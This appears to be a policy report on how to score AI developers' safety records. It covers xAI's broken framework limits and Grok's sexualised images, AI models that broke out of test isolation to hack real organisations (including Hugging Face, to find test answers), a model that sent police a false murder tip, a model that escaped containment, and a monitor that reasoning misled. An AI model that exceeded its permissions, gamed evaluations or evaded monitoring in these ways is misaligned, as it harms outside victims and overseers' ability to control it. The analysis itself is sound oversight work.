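| July 2025 | | Grok praises Hitler; xAI releases Grok 4 without a system card |
| August 2025 | First full framework; Grok 4's model card | Grok Code Fast 1 exceeds the framework's limit on dishonesty |
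| December 2025 | Framework revised for SB 53 | Sexualised images start to spread on X |
| January 2026 | | xAI restricts Grok's image tools twice |
| June 2026 | New framework without numerical limits | |
| July 2026 | | Grok 4.5 reportedly launches without a card; Grok Build uploads too much customer code |
| August 2026 | Grok 4.6's card appears on release day | |

### A draft that covered no existing model

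xAI met the Seoul deadline for publishing a framework with a draft on 10 February 2025, in which xAI (2025) said it planned to release an updated version within three months. The draft applied only to future models "not currently in development". In a revision ten days later, xAI (2025) still gave most of its limits as "X%", with an example beside each.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, listed xAI among the companies that had not kept every part of the Seoul promise, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025). That seems fair, because the Seoul text asks for thresholds and xAI had not yet chosen any. *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now* (Çelebi, 2025) reports that the group also noticed when xAI's own deadline of 10 May passed without an update. xAI published its full framework on 20 August, 102 days after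 that deadline and six months after the Seoul deadline. The Seoul deadline matters more to a grader, since xAI had only said that it "planned" to meet its own.

### Extremist posts and Grok 4

In May 2025 Grok began raising the false claim of a "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about other subjects. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions and promised to publish those instructions, tighten its internal reviews and have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

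Two months later Grok posted antisemitic statements and praised Adolf Hitler. According to *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*, xAI deleted the posts, apologised and said a code update had made Grok rely too heavily on extremist views from X users. The draft framework did not cover such posts, since it concentrated on mass violence, weapons and loss of control, and it did not apply to the version of Grok that wrote them. But the promises xAI made in May did apply, and a grader could reasonably ask why the new monitors had not stopped the posts sooner.

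Days after those posts, xAI released Grok 4 without a system card (Fortune, 2025). SaferAI treats this as a failure to follow xAI's framework, but that is doubtful because xAI's draft excluded models already in development. xAI (2025) later said that Grok 4 had begun training around September 2024, so it was already in development when xAI wrote the draft. The Seoul promise to report publicly did cover Grok 4, but set no deadline. xAI published a card on 20 August, 42 days after the launch, whereas Google took 22 days for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

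### A limit exceeded within about a week

In the August framework, xAI (2025) set two conditions for releasing a model. The model had to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and its dishonesty rate on a test called MASK had to be below 50%.

MASK compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to mislead. In one example, the model first plays a zoo's marketing assistant and tells a tourist whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. Then, as an ordinary assistant, it answers the same question. If the two answers conflict, the first counts as a lie.

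Other parts of the framework had weakened since February. In the draft, xAI said it "would immediately notify" law enforcement of an imminent threat, though it called this a potential step. By August, it said it "may notify" them if it decides this is warranted. It had also dropped the example limits on dangerous capabilities, such as 30% on a set of hacking challenges.

xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), dated six days after the framework, gives the new coding model a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. xAI argued that this was not a serious concern because it did not expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant. It also considered the model low-risk because it had weaker dangerous capabilities than Grok 4. But in the same card xAI acknowledged that customers could use it as a general chatbot, and gave that as its reason for running the test.

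AI Lab Watch, Zach Stein-Perlman's scorecard project, pointed out the breach in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, and Drew's *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* brought it to a wider audience. The framework makes no exception for coding models, but it does say that the benefits of a particular type of release could conceivably outweigh the risk a benchmark identifies. xAI could have relied on that clause, but it mentioned neither the clause nor the limit in the card. A grader should record the breach as a clear lapse.

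The lapse is better evidence about xAI's reliability than about danger. Stein-Perlman considers MASK almost irrelevant to catastrophic risk, because a model with hidden goals could behave honestly whenever it suspected it was being tested. He also thinks a 50% limit is far too high, since evasive answers don't count as dishonest. Grok 2 lied in 63% of cases and was honest in 14%.

Nor was the coding model the only one over the limit. Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning* lists a dishonesty rate of 47% for Grok 4 Fast when it reasons before answering, and 63% when it doesn't. Grok 4.1 Thinking followed with 49%. (Gallagher calls that figure an honesty rate, but describes it as just below the threshold, so she evidently means dishonesty.)

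xAI's safeguards also had a gap in an area that the framework does treat as central. xAI reported that Grok 4 answered at most 1% of harmful queries in its tests. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* reports that, after xAI published this claim, the model still complied with a direct request for procedures to make sarin, a nerve agent. It refused about a week later. One answer cannot show that Grok exceeded the one-in-20 limit, but it suggests that xAI's test questions were easier to refuse than real ones.

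### The sexualised images

In late December 2025, X users began asking Grok to edit photographs of women, and in some cases children, to show them in bikinis or underwear. Grok posted the results publicly. xAI could have foreseen this, because TechCrunch had mentioned a report in May that Grok would undress photos of women on request. 512 Pixels' *xAI Has Failed to Publish Final Version of Its Safety Policy* quotes the passage.

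Bloomberg reported that Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, examined 24 hours of Grok's posts in early January and counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudified" images an hour. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X once sued, extrapolated from a sample of 20,000 images and estimated that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

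Oh's rate would give about 1.8 million images over eleven days. The two counts cover different periods and may use different definitions of a sexualised image, so the gap is not surprising. Neither measures how many images showed real people who had not consented. Even if the larger estimate were several times too high, the number would still be very large.

xAI responded twice. On 9 January it limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, which left the tool available to anyone willing to pay. On 14 January it said it had stopped Grok's account on X from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, for subscribers as well. Musk said he knew of no naked images of minors that Grok had made.

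The second restriction helped less than xAI's announcement implied. Reuters reported in February that its journalists had asked Grok to sexualise photographs of themselves and colleagues, often telling it that the person had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in the first round and 29 of 43 in a second round later in January. xAI replied "Legacy Media Lies" to Reuters and did not address the results.

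### What the framework promised about them

xAI had revised its framework on 30 December, when the images were already spreading. The new version applied SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, which requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The images fall well outside that definition.

The framework also covered harms short of catastrophe. Under what it called its basic refusal policy, xAI said it trained and instructed its public models to decline requests that showed clear intent to commit crimes with a risk of severe harm to others. Its model card for Grok Code Fast 1 lists child sexual abuse material among the things its safety policy prohibits. xAI therefore probably failed to follow its own policy where users asked for sexual images of children. It could argue that it promised only to train its models to refuse, not that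 they always would, but that defense is weak when there may have been thousands of failures.

The answer is less clear for images of adults, because laws on pictures of people in bikinis vary by country and xAI did not define "severe harm". xAI also wrote that it monitored Grok on X and responded rapidly to risks, but only to risks "such as the kind contemplated" in the framework, a qualification readers could easily miss.

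The table shows what a grader of adherence and a grader of harm would each record.

| Event | Promise at stake | Adherence | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full framework six months late | Seoul deadline | Lapse | None directly |
| Extremist posts, July 2025 | Monitoring promised in May | Possible lapse | Moderate |
| Grok 4's late card | Public reporting, no deadline | Probable lapse | None known |
| Grok Code Fast 1's release | Dishonesty below 50% | Clear lapse | None known |
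| Sexualised images of adults | Refusing seriously harmful crimes | Unclear | Severe |
| Sexualised images of children | The same | Probable lapse | Severe |

xAI's clearest lapse, a coding model's test score, has no known victims. The images caused the most harm, but for most of them nobody can say with confidence that xAI broke a promise in its framework. A grader who looked only at adherence would therefore be most critical of the test score. Grading only on harm would mean ignoring that score, although it shows that xAI did not follow its written limits when deciding what to release.

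In xAI's defence, companies wrote these frameworks for severe risks, which is all the Seoul commitments required. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does not cover sexual images either. It would be unfair to call an incident a broken promise when the company had never promised to prevent it. But the harm is no smaller because the framework is narrow, so a scorecard needs a separate entry for harms outside a company's commitments. Graders could then check whether the company had extended its policy by the scorecard's next edition.

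### What xAI changed in 2026

By that test, xAI's written policy has improved somewhat. In its June 2026 framework, xAI (2026) added harmful manipulation as a main risk, mentioned harm to fundamental rights, and promised a full risk assessment at least once a year. It also required that a model's risks be found acceptable before public release, which is firmer than anything in the earlier versions. But xAI did not mention sexualised images, and it removed both numerical limits. If it released another model like Grok Code Fast 1, outsiders would have no published number to judge it against.

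xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reported tests for harmful manipulation in April, before the company's framework covered that risk. xAI has been less consistent about publishing model cards. Park (2026), in *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6*, reports that Grok 4.5 launched on 9 July without one. A card for that model now exists, but if xAI published it after the launch, the company may have broken SB 53 as well as repeating its lapse with Grok 4. xAI did better with the next model. Its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) is dated 12 August, the day the model was released in Europe.

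In July a security researcher found that Grok Build, the company's coding tool, was uploading far more of customers' code than it needed, possibly including passwords and other credentials. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) reports that the uploads appeared to stop soon after the researcher published the findings, and that the company wiped the data. Customers may still have to replace any credentials that were uploaded. Unlike the images, this incident involves a subject the new framework covers, because the framework describes measures to protect "personal data and user content". That wording is too general to show that the company violated the framework.

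### From fourth to seventh

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index ranked xAI fourth in Winter 2025, with a D, and seventh in Summer 2026, with an F. The institute does not break down the decline by cause, but its reviewers' comments on each domain allow a rough breakdown.

| Reviewers' criticism | Domain | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| "Mass generation" of child sexual abuse material, and users "nudifying" people, including minors | Current Harms | F |
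| No tests of AI's ability to do AI research; weak attempts to bring out a model's full abilities | Risk Assessment | D- |
| Nobody with defined authority over release decisions; no audit or oversight body | Safety Frameworks | D |
| Little engagement with the risk of losing control of advanced AI | Existential Safety | F |

Only the first of these criticisms is about incidents. The images lowered xAI's grade, but it would have lost fourth place without them. If reviewers had given xAI the C- for Current Harms that Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received, its overall score would have risen from 0.65 to between 0.82 and 0.93, depending on how low its F was. That would have put it fifth at best, far behind Meta, whose rise from sixth to fourth with a score of 1.32 moved xAI down a place.

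The Future of Life Institute advises xAI to build a substantial safety team, test for more dangerous capabilities and tie its thresholds to release decisions. None of its recommendations to the company mentions image generation. Reviewers called xAI's thresholds "effectively non-binding", which describes what happened with Grok Code Fast 1 well. Microsoft, which sells access to Grok, gives some support to the reviewers' view of the models. Microsoft's *Grok-4.20 Reasoning* tells customers that the company's own evaluation found the model less safe than others it offers directly, and requires them to add safeguards.

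xAI has done little to put its side to the graders. It did not answer the institute's survey, for the first time since the Index began, so reviewers had to rely on public evidence. One of the seven also leads an organisation that has campaigned against the company. Sneha Revanur is president of Encode, which, as WIRED reports, signed a letter before SpaceX's share sale arguing that xAI's poor safety record could affect how investors saw the combined company. Outsiders cannot check whether her confidential grades were unusually harsh. The institute's evidence also predates xAI's new framework and the discovery of the Grok Build uploads.

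## The 2026 testing incidents: does disclosure lower a company's grade?

Between July and October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed or confirmed that their models had reached real computer systems outside the company during tests. Outsiders could hardly have seen these failures, unlike Grok's worst failures, which happened in public on X. Most of what the public knows about the testing incidents comes from the companies themselves, so a grader who deducts points for each known incident may be penalizing the companies that searched hardest and published most. The AI Safety Index stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, before any of these disclosures.

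### Who disclosed what, and when

The most serious case involved Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well several models could carry out cyberattacks, with some safeguards switched off and the models supposedly cut off from the internet. The models reached the internet anyway, broke into Hugging Face's systems to find the test's answers, and obtained a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI traced it to its own models. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged its part on 21 July and promised a technical report. Fortune (2026) reported three days later that AI executives were demanding more detail.

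OpenAI published the details on 26 August in a technical report and a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The research groups METR and Redwood Research published their own investigation the same day. According to OpenAI's own timeline, one of its teams had noticed forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not grasp what that meant. OpenAI was not monitoring its models' reasoning in these tests, though it did so in much of its other work. It concluded that the monitoring system it had in place by late August would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the break-in.

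OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July and had found three incidents by the next day. Anthropic had told its Claude models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected, and the models broke into three real organisations. Anthropic had reached two of the organisations by 30 July, and neither had noticed the break-in. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident.

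The UK AI Security Institute reported one case involving Anthropic's models before Anthropic did. On 4 August, the institute disclosed that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions during one of its tests, in which the institute had deliberately allowed internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), this happened in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations.

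Meta and Google had incidents too. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* lists Meta among the companies that have revealed such cases. In September The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. To compare how quickly all four developers disclosed their incidents, a grader would need to know when Meta and Google found theirs and told the victims, as well as the dates of the news reports.

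| Incident | First disclosed by | Time from event to disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, 16 July; OpenAI, 21 July | 5 days; 10 days for OpenAI |
| Claude models break into three organisations | Anthropic, 30 July | Three to four months for the earliest |
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 does the same | Anthropic, 9 September | About eight months |
| Six lesser OpenAI incidents | OpenAI, 16 September | About eleven months for the earliest |
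| Claude sends police a false murder tip | Anthropic, 9 October | 83 days |

Both companies changed their practices. OpenAI now isolates its tests more strictly and monitors the reasoning of its more capable models whenever it trains or tests them with tools. After the most severe alerts, its staff must stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Anthropic added monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen, and set requirements for outside partners who test models without safeguards, as it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It also paused some training, but neither company was stopping development, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

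### Detection bias

The number of incidents on a company's record depends on how many happen, what share the company detects and what share of those it discloses. Detection bias is the error of treating the recorded number as the true number. It can reverse a ranking. For example, suppose a hypothetical developer, Dunmore, has fewer incidents than another, Larkfield. If Dunmore monitors its tests closely and Larkfield rarely reads its logs, Dunmore can still have more incidents on its record and rank lower.

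| | Dunmore | Larkfield |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that happened | 10 | 40 |
| Share detected | 80% | 10% |
| Share of detected incidents disclosed | 100% | 50% |
| Incidents on record | 8 | 2 |

Larkfield has four times as many incidents as Dunmore but a quarter as many on record. If Dunmore improved its monitoring until it caught everything, its record would worsen from eight incidents to ten, even though its models behaved the same.

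Hospitals have the same problem. For *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), Amy Edmondson studied medication errors in eight nursing units at two hospitals. Investigators recorded errors over about six months, nurses answered a survey about their teams, and an observer who had seen neither set of results visited the units. The highest recorded error rate was about ten times the lowest. Units with better-rated managers tended to have higher recorded rates, although Edmondson had expected well-led teams to make fewer errors. Her explanation, which the observer's visits supported, was that nurses in those units felt able to discuss their mistakes. The sample was small and nobody could count undetected errors, so the study can't establish which units made the most errors.

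Anthropic's searches show how an incident count can change without any change in the models. Anthropic explains in its September report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, that its July review missed a set of test runs with internet access. It noticed them in August, while gathering material for METR, and found the fourth incident among them. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, some 3,400 times as many as in July, and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

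A grader can use overlapping searches like these to estimate how many incidents remain undiscovered. Biologists estimate the size of an animal population the same way, by multiplying the sizes of two catches and dividing by the number of animals caught both times. One of Anthropic's searches found three incidents, and the other found the same three plus one more. The estimated total is therefore 3 × 4 ÷ 3 = 4, so by this estimate no incidents remain undiscovered.

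The estimate depends on the searches being independent, and they were not. Anthropic already knew about all four incidents when it began the larger search. It also used AI to read the transcripts both times, so both searches could have missed the same incidents. When Anthropic later tested a new monitor on the incident involving Mythos 5, the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the setting was simulated and no real harm was possible.

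Public databases add to the bias. The OECD's incident monitor has an entry on the July cases, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), dated 1 September, the day after Anthropic described its new security measures. The victims that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not detected the intrusions themselves. Without Anthropic's review, those cases might never have entered the database, so a grader who counts such entries is partly counting companies' own disclosures.

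### Grading the response

One remedy is to ignore the number of incidents and grade how a company handled each one: how it found out, how soon it told the victims and the public, whether outsiders checked its account, and whether the same thing happened again.

By this measure OpenAI and Anthropic look similar, because both were slow to notice their incidents but quick to disclose them. OpenAI missed the meaning of what its staff had seen in May, but disclosed the intrusion two days after the alert that led to its discovery. Anthropic disclosed its three incidents six days after finding them, but it had not examined its logs closely enough to notice break-ins dating back to April, and might have taken even longer if a competitor had not disclosed first.

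Disclosing an incident quickly can make the explanation less accurate. In July Anthropic judged its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", meaning that the test setup was more at fault than the model. By September it had concluded that its models had dismissed good evidence that their targets were real, and had recklessly pursued the task. It said it should not have relied so heavily on what the models claimed to believe. A grader should treat a company's first explanation as provisional and give the company credit for publishing a correction, since penalising corrections would encourage companies to delay disclosure or defend their first explanation.

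If companies were graded on how they respond to incidents, Larkfield would be graded only on the two it chose to disclose, and a company that found none would have no grade. Ignoring the number of incidents would also be too generous to a company that apologised well each time but kept repeating the same failure.

### Crediting self-report

A grader can instead reduce the penalty for incidents that a company discloses itself. Suppose a company loses 10 points for an incident it discloses and 20 for one it hides that later comes out. A company that cares only about its score will disclose if it thinks the chance of exposure is above 50%. If the grader cuts the penalty for disclosed incidents to 5 points, the company will disclose if it thinks that chance is above 25%.

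The chance of exposure may be even lower than 25% for incidents that the victims haven't noticed. If it were only 10%, the grader would have to cut the penalty for disclosure from 10 points to two, which comes close to forgiving the incident. It would be better to keep the disclosure penalty at five points and raise the concealment penalty to more than 50.

American aviation has long had a version of this bargain. A pilot who breaks a rule by accident and reports it within ten days to a confidential programme run by NASA can usually avoid a fine or suspension, but the Federal Aviation Administration may still find that the pilot broke the rule. A scorecard could likewise reduce the deduction but keep the incident on the company's record.

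Companies may also disclose incidents for publicity, because a break-in is evidence of a powerful model. An analyst quoted in Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* joked that Anthropic was boasting of having outdone OpenAI. The joke has some basis, since Anthropic's July post listed several ways its incidents compared favourably with OpenAI's. A grader can't prevent the publicity, but can make the credit for disclosure smaller than the penalty for the incident, so that a company that has an incident and reports it always scores lower than if it had not had one.

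Credit for disclosure should also depend on who disclosed the incident first. Anthropic earns credit for the July cases but not for the one the UK institute reported. OpenAI deserves only partial credit for the Hugging Face incident because the victim had already disclosed it, although OpenAI did volunteer that its own models were responsible.

### Requiring everyone to report

*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has given itself six business days to publish straightforward cases and 12 to publish those needing a minor investigation. Complex cases, usually those involving other companies, have no fixed deadline, so an incident like the one at Hugging Face could take longer. Kai Chen, a research lead at OpenAI, told Fried and Sabin that there was "no industry wide framework with explicit disclosure standards".

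A law could set the same reporting rule for every company. California's SB 53 does not do so yet, since its reporting rules did not cover the Hugging Face break-in. But a duty to report would correct only part of the bias. If Dunmore and Larkfield had to disclose everything they detected, Dunmore would report eight incidents and Larkfield four, so Larkfield would still look twice as safe. If the law also required both to monitor well enough to catch 80% of incidents, Larkfield would report 32. An auditor could check the detection rate by planting a known number of fake incidents in a company's logs and counting how many its monitors found.

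A duty to report combined with a minimum standard of monitoring is therefore the best of the three remedies, but it requires legislation. Graders can adopt the other two now. They can grade a company's response to each incident, give limited credit for self-report, and use incident counts only to track one company over time while its monitoring stays the same. They can also ask every company how many test transcripts it has searched, which would help readers interpret a record with no incidents.

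### The Philadelphia murder tip

Critics can fairly ask whether giving credit for disclosure excuses the failure. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about a real unsolved killing and had a form for sending tips to the Philadelphia police. The model used the form to submit a made-up sighting of someone who matched the suspect's description, although the page gave no description.

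Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not prohibited forms. The tip went to spam and the police did not investigate it, but they called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Most of that delay came before Anthropic knew about the tip. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that the company found it in its logs on 28 September, 72 days after the event. Anthropic had published a search of 481 million transcripts 19 days earlier, but that search had not alerted it to the tip. Anthropic disclosed the tip 11 days after finding it, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which also covers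 other unauthorised actions, some on US government websites. It did not name the organisations, partly at their request, and said the cases had "minimal real-world impact".

A grader can credit the disclosure without excusing the rest by scoring the false tip and the delay in noticing it separately. Suppose the grader deducts four points for the tip and four for the 72 days it went unnoticed. If self-reporting halves a penalty, it should halve only the one for the tip, because Anthropic's disclosure in October did not shorten the delay. Anthropic would then lose six points instead of eight.

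The small impact should not reduce the penalty much either. Anthropic deserves no credit for the spam filter that kept the tip from detectives. The company had sent a model to act on random live websites, where forms are common, so somebody should have foreseen the problem. In Anthropic's favour, the tip came before its disclosures of 30 July, so the company was not ignoring a public warning. It has since switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring catches such behaviour.

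### How to score OpenAI's September pause

OpenAI interrupted its work several times in 2026. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026), published the day before the company admitted its part in the Hugging Face break-in, describes how it paused staff access to an internal model that had failed in unexpected ways. In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on the models it was preparing for release. On 20 September it stopped all training and testing of its most capable models, and it resumed on 1 October.

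The September pause was a response to failure. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that a research model had escaped a restricted training environment that day and that the mechanism for stopping it failed. OpenAI had published its account of the Hugging Face incident, and of the stronger isolation it was building, 25 days earlier. A second escape so soon after a warning deserves a heavier penalty than a first one, even though this one did far less damage.

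OpenAI also showed some restraint in pausing. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported on 11 September that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff he might seek a voluntary pause with rival companies, so the idea came before the escape. OpenAI also stopped much more than the one training run that had gone wrong. But it was so short of computing power that month that it had closed its $200 subscription to new customers. If the idle chips could serve existing customers, the pause may have been less of a sacrifice than it seemed.

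A grader should record the escape and the pause separately, so that a good response doesn't cancel the failure. The entry for the pause can be fairly generous. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and OpenAI then added them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes training without live internet access and a central system that can halt a job's output within 35 seconds, which directly addresses the failed stop. But OpenAI alone decided when it was confident enough, so it should get more credit for the repairs, which outsiders can ask to test, than for the 11-day pause.

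OpenAI's decision on 28 September to delay GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of restraint, because the company held back a finished product on its own assessment, before any customer had used it. Its head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", because it had become more persistent and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. Outside pressure may have helped, since AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day.

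The September pause might even have been required. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises to halt development when a model reaches the Critical level without adequate safeguards, and the company wrote in August that its Astra models "may have cyber-critical capabilities". If one of them had reached that level by 20 September, a grader should record the pause as adherence to the framework instead of voluntary restraint. The grader would also have to ask why OpenAI had not stopped sooner, and whether its safeguards met the Critical standard when training resumed on 1 October.

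## Controversy screening in ESG ratings as a model

ESG raters have combined companies' written policies with reports of misconduct for about two decades. Their ratings score companies on environmental, social and governance matters, such as pollution, treatment of workers and shareholder rights, and investment funds use the ratings to decide what to buy. Raters take much of their evidence from what companies publish about themselves, so they add controversy screening, which tracks reported misconduct and lowers or caps a company's rating in response.

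MSCI, an American index company and one of the largest ESG raters, grades companies from AAA to CCC. It describes the grade as an opinion on how well a company manages ESG risks that could affect its finances, compared with others in its industry (MSCI, 2026). A high grade therefore doesn't mean that a company does little harm, and an oil company can earn a better grade than a software company.

### How MSCI grades a case

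MSCI opens a case when a public source it has vetted reports an allegation. It does not check whether the allegation is true, and according to MSCI's *Procedures of Engagement with Rated Items* it does not visit companies. In its controversy rules, MSCI (2026) grades severity by how irreparable the alleged harm is and how far it spread.

| People affected | Very serious harm | Serious harm | Medium harm | Minimal or potential harm |
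|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 or more | Very severe | Severe | Severe | Moderate |
| 25–999 | Very severe | Severe | Moderate | Moderate |
| 10–24 | Severe | Moderate | Minor | Minor |
| Fewer than 10 | Moderate | Moderate | Minor | Minor |

MSCI raises the severity by one level if the company allegedly obstructed an investigation, covered up the event or punished workers who spoke out. It then decides whether the company's role was direct or indirect. It usually treats the role as indirect if outsiders misused a product or if the company's role is still under investigation.

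These judgements produce a score. An ongoing case in which the company played a direct role scores 0 if it is very severe, 1 if severe, 4 if moderate and 6 if minor. An indirect role adds one point, as does each of two steps towards resolution. A company with no cases scores 10. The scores correspond to flags: red for 0, orange for 1, yellow for 2 to 4 and green for anything higher.

A company's overall score is the score of its worst case. This reduces the penalty for finding and disclosing more incidents. If the hypothetical developer Dunmore had eight moderate incidents on record and Larkfield had two, they would receive the same score. But a company that keeps repeating a moderate failure also receives no further penalty after the first. MSCI had a rule for downgrading companies over patterns of cases but removed it in October 2025.

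MSCI may also conclude a case because public criticism has stopped, whatever the company has done about it. This can happen after three years without criticism for a very severe case, two years for a severe case and one year for a moderate case. MSCI then removes the case from the company's profile a year after concluding it. It typically removes minor cases a year after opening them.

### Grok's images under MSCI's rules

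MSCI rated SpaceX, which owns the chatbot Grok, on 11 June 2026, the day before its shares began trading. Eco-Business' *SpaceX's rock bottom ESG rating reignites debate over sustainability scores* reports a CCC rating, a controversy score of 1 and an orange flag, but does not say which case produced the flag. Grok's sexualised images are a plausible cause. According to the OECD's *SpaceX Faces Legal and Reputational Fallout Over Grok AI's Explicit Content* (2026), SpaceX disclosed the problem in its filing for the share sale and had reserved over $500 million for possible litigation losses.

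MSCI's rules allow at least three readings of that case. All of them assume that the images affected at least 1,000 people and that the case is ongoing.

| Reading | Severity | Role | Score and flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual abuse of minors, caused by the product | Very severe | Direct | 0, red |
| Sexual abuse of minors, caused by users' misuse | Very severe | Indirect | 1, orange |
| Sexual harassment, caused by the product | Severe | Direct | 1, orange |

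SpaceX's overall score of 1 means none of its cases scored 0, so if MSCI had opened a case on the images, it had either rejected the first reading or not yet applied it. The choice matters to investors because a red flag can make a company fail MSCI's screens for compliance with international norms, while an orange flag only puts it on a watch list.

A detailed grid can make a grader's reasoning easier to follow, but the grader still has to decide whether a chatbot's picture is the company's act or the user's. MSCI's distinction between direct and indirect roles is easier to apply to a case like the espionage campaign that used Claude, because the attackers were clearly outsiders. Grok made and posted the pictures itself, so a grader of AI developers should record a direct role for xAI even though users asked for them.

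### Deduct, cap or flag

MSCI publishes the flag for a controversy case separately from the ESG rating, deducts points for the case within the rating, and bars any company directly involved in an ongoing very severe case from the top grade, AAA.

MSCI's *ESG Ratings Methodology* (2024) explains how the deductions worked until March 2026. For each environmental or social issue, MSCI scored a company's management from 0 to 10, based on its policies, programmes and performance, and then subtracted points for controversies. A very severe case cost 5 points if it suggested a structural weakness that could cause future trouble and 3 if it didn't. A moderate case cost 1.3 or 0.8. MSCI then combined management with exposure, which is how much of the risk a company's business involves:

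Issue score = 7 − (exposure − management)

Exposure scores below 2 counted as 2, and issue scores had to stay between 0 and 10. A company with an exposure score of 6 and a management score of 9 got an issue score of 7 − (6 − 9) = 10. After a very severe structural case, its management score fell to 4 and its issue score to 5. But each environmental or social issue typically made up only 5% to 30% of the total, so this 5-point loss lowered the overall score by 0.25 to 1.5 points out of 10, before MSCI's industry adjustment. Each letter grade covered about 1.4 points. A company could therefore keep its grade after one of the worst cases MSCI recognises if the case concerned a low-weight issue.

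Since March 2026, the size of the deduction has depended on the case's severity and status and on the company's role, according to MSCI's *ESG Ratings Model History* (2026). MSCI (2025) had told clients in advance that indirect and concluded cases would count for less. In an example for clients, MSCI (2026) deducts 1.3 points from a company's score of 9.0 for privacy practices, leaving 7.7.

Other raters have their own versions of controversy screening. S&P Global's *MSA Methodology Guidebook* describes a score multiplier, and ISS STOXX's *Corporate Rating Methodology and Research Process* covers how controversies affect a company's rating.

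Two hypothetical AI developers illustrate the differences. Larkfield has a strong policy worth 80 points, and Ashby has a weak one worth 35. Each breaks the same promise by releasing a model before its outside testers have finished.

| Design | Larkfield | Ashby |
|---|---|---|
| Deduct 20 points | 60 | 15 |
| Cap the score at 40 | 40 | 35 |
| Multiply by 0.7 | 56 | 24.5 |
| Separate flag | 80, red flag | 35, red flag |

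With a deduction, Larkfield still scores higher than a rival that has a policy score of 50 and broke no promises, so a well-written policy can make up for a breach. A cap prevents that, but it takes no points from Ashby, and any other company already below 40 could also break promises without losing points. The multiplier takes 24 points from Larkfield and only 10.5 from Ashby for the same act. A separate flag avoids all these distortions, though a reader who looks only at the number will miss it.

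A flag is the best default for AI developers because readers can see both the policy score and the conduct record and decide how to combine them. A cap is worth adding for rare, serious breaches that the company does not dispute, as long as a company already below the cap is also penalized.

People still have to apply whichever design a rater chooses. MIT Sloan describes a study that reconstructed MSCI's scoring and found signs that its review committees often adjusted scores to keep companies from crossing a grade boundary. Shares in companies whose downgrades went through fell by about 2.8% on average over the following year, so a suppressed downgrade may have deprived investors of a useful warning. MSCI replies that its current ratings, which cover about 9,000 companies, show no systematic bunching near the boundaries, and that it dealt with earlier patterns by updating its method. This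 reply defends the current ratings better than the past ones. A grader of AI developers could avoid the dispute by publishing both the score its rules produced and any change a committee made to it.

### Sustainalytics and RepRisk

Sustainalytics, a rater owned by the investment research company Morningstar, groups related incidents into events. It rates controversies from category 1 to category 5, the worst, according to its *Information Center for Issuers*. Its *Controversies Research* (2021) described a process in which staff screened the news daily, an analyst proposed a rating, a colleague reviewed it and a committee of senior staff approved any large change.

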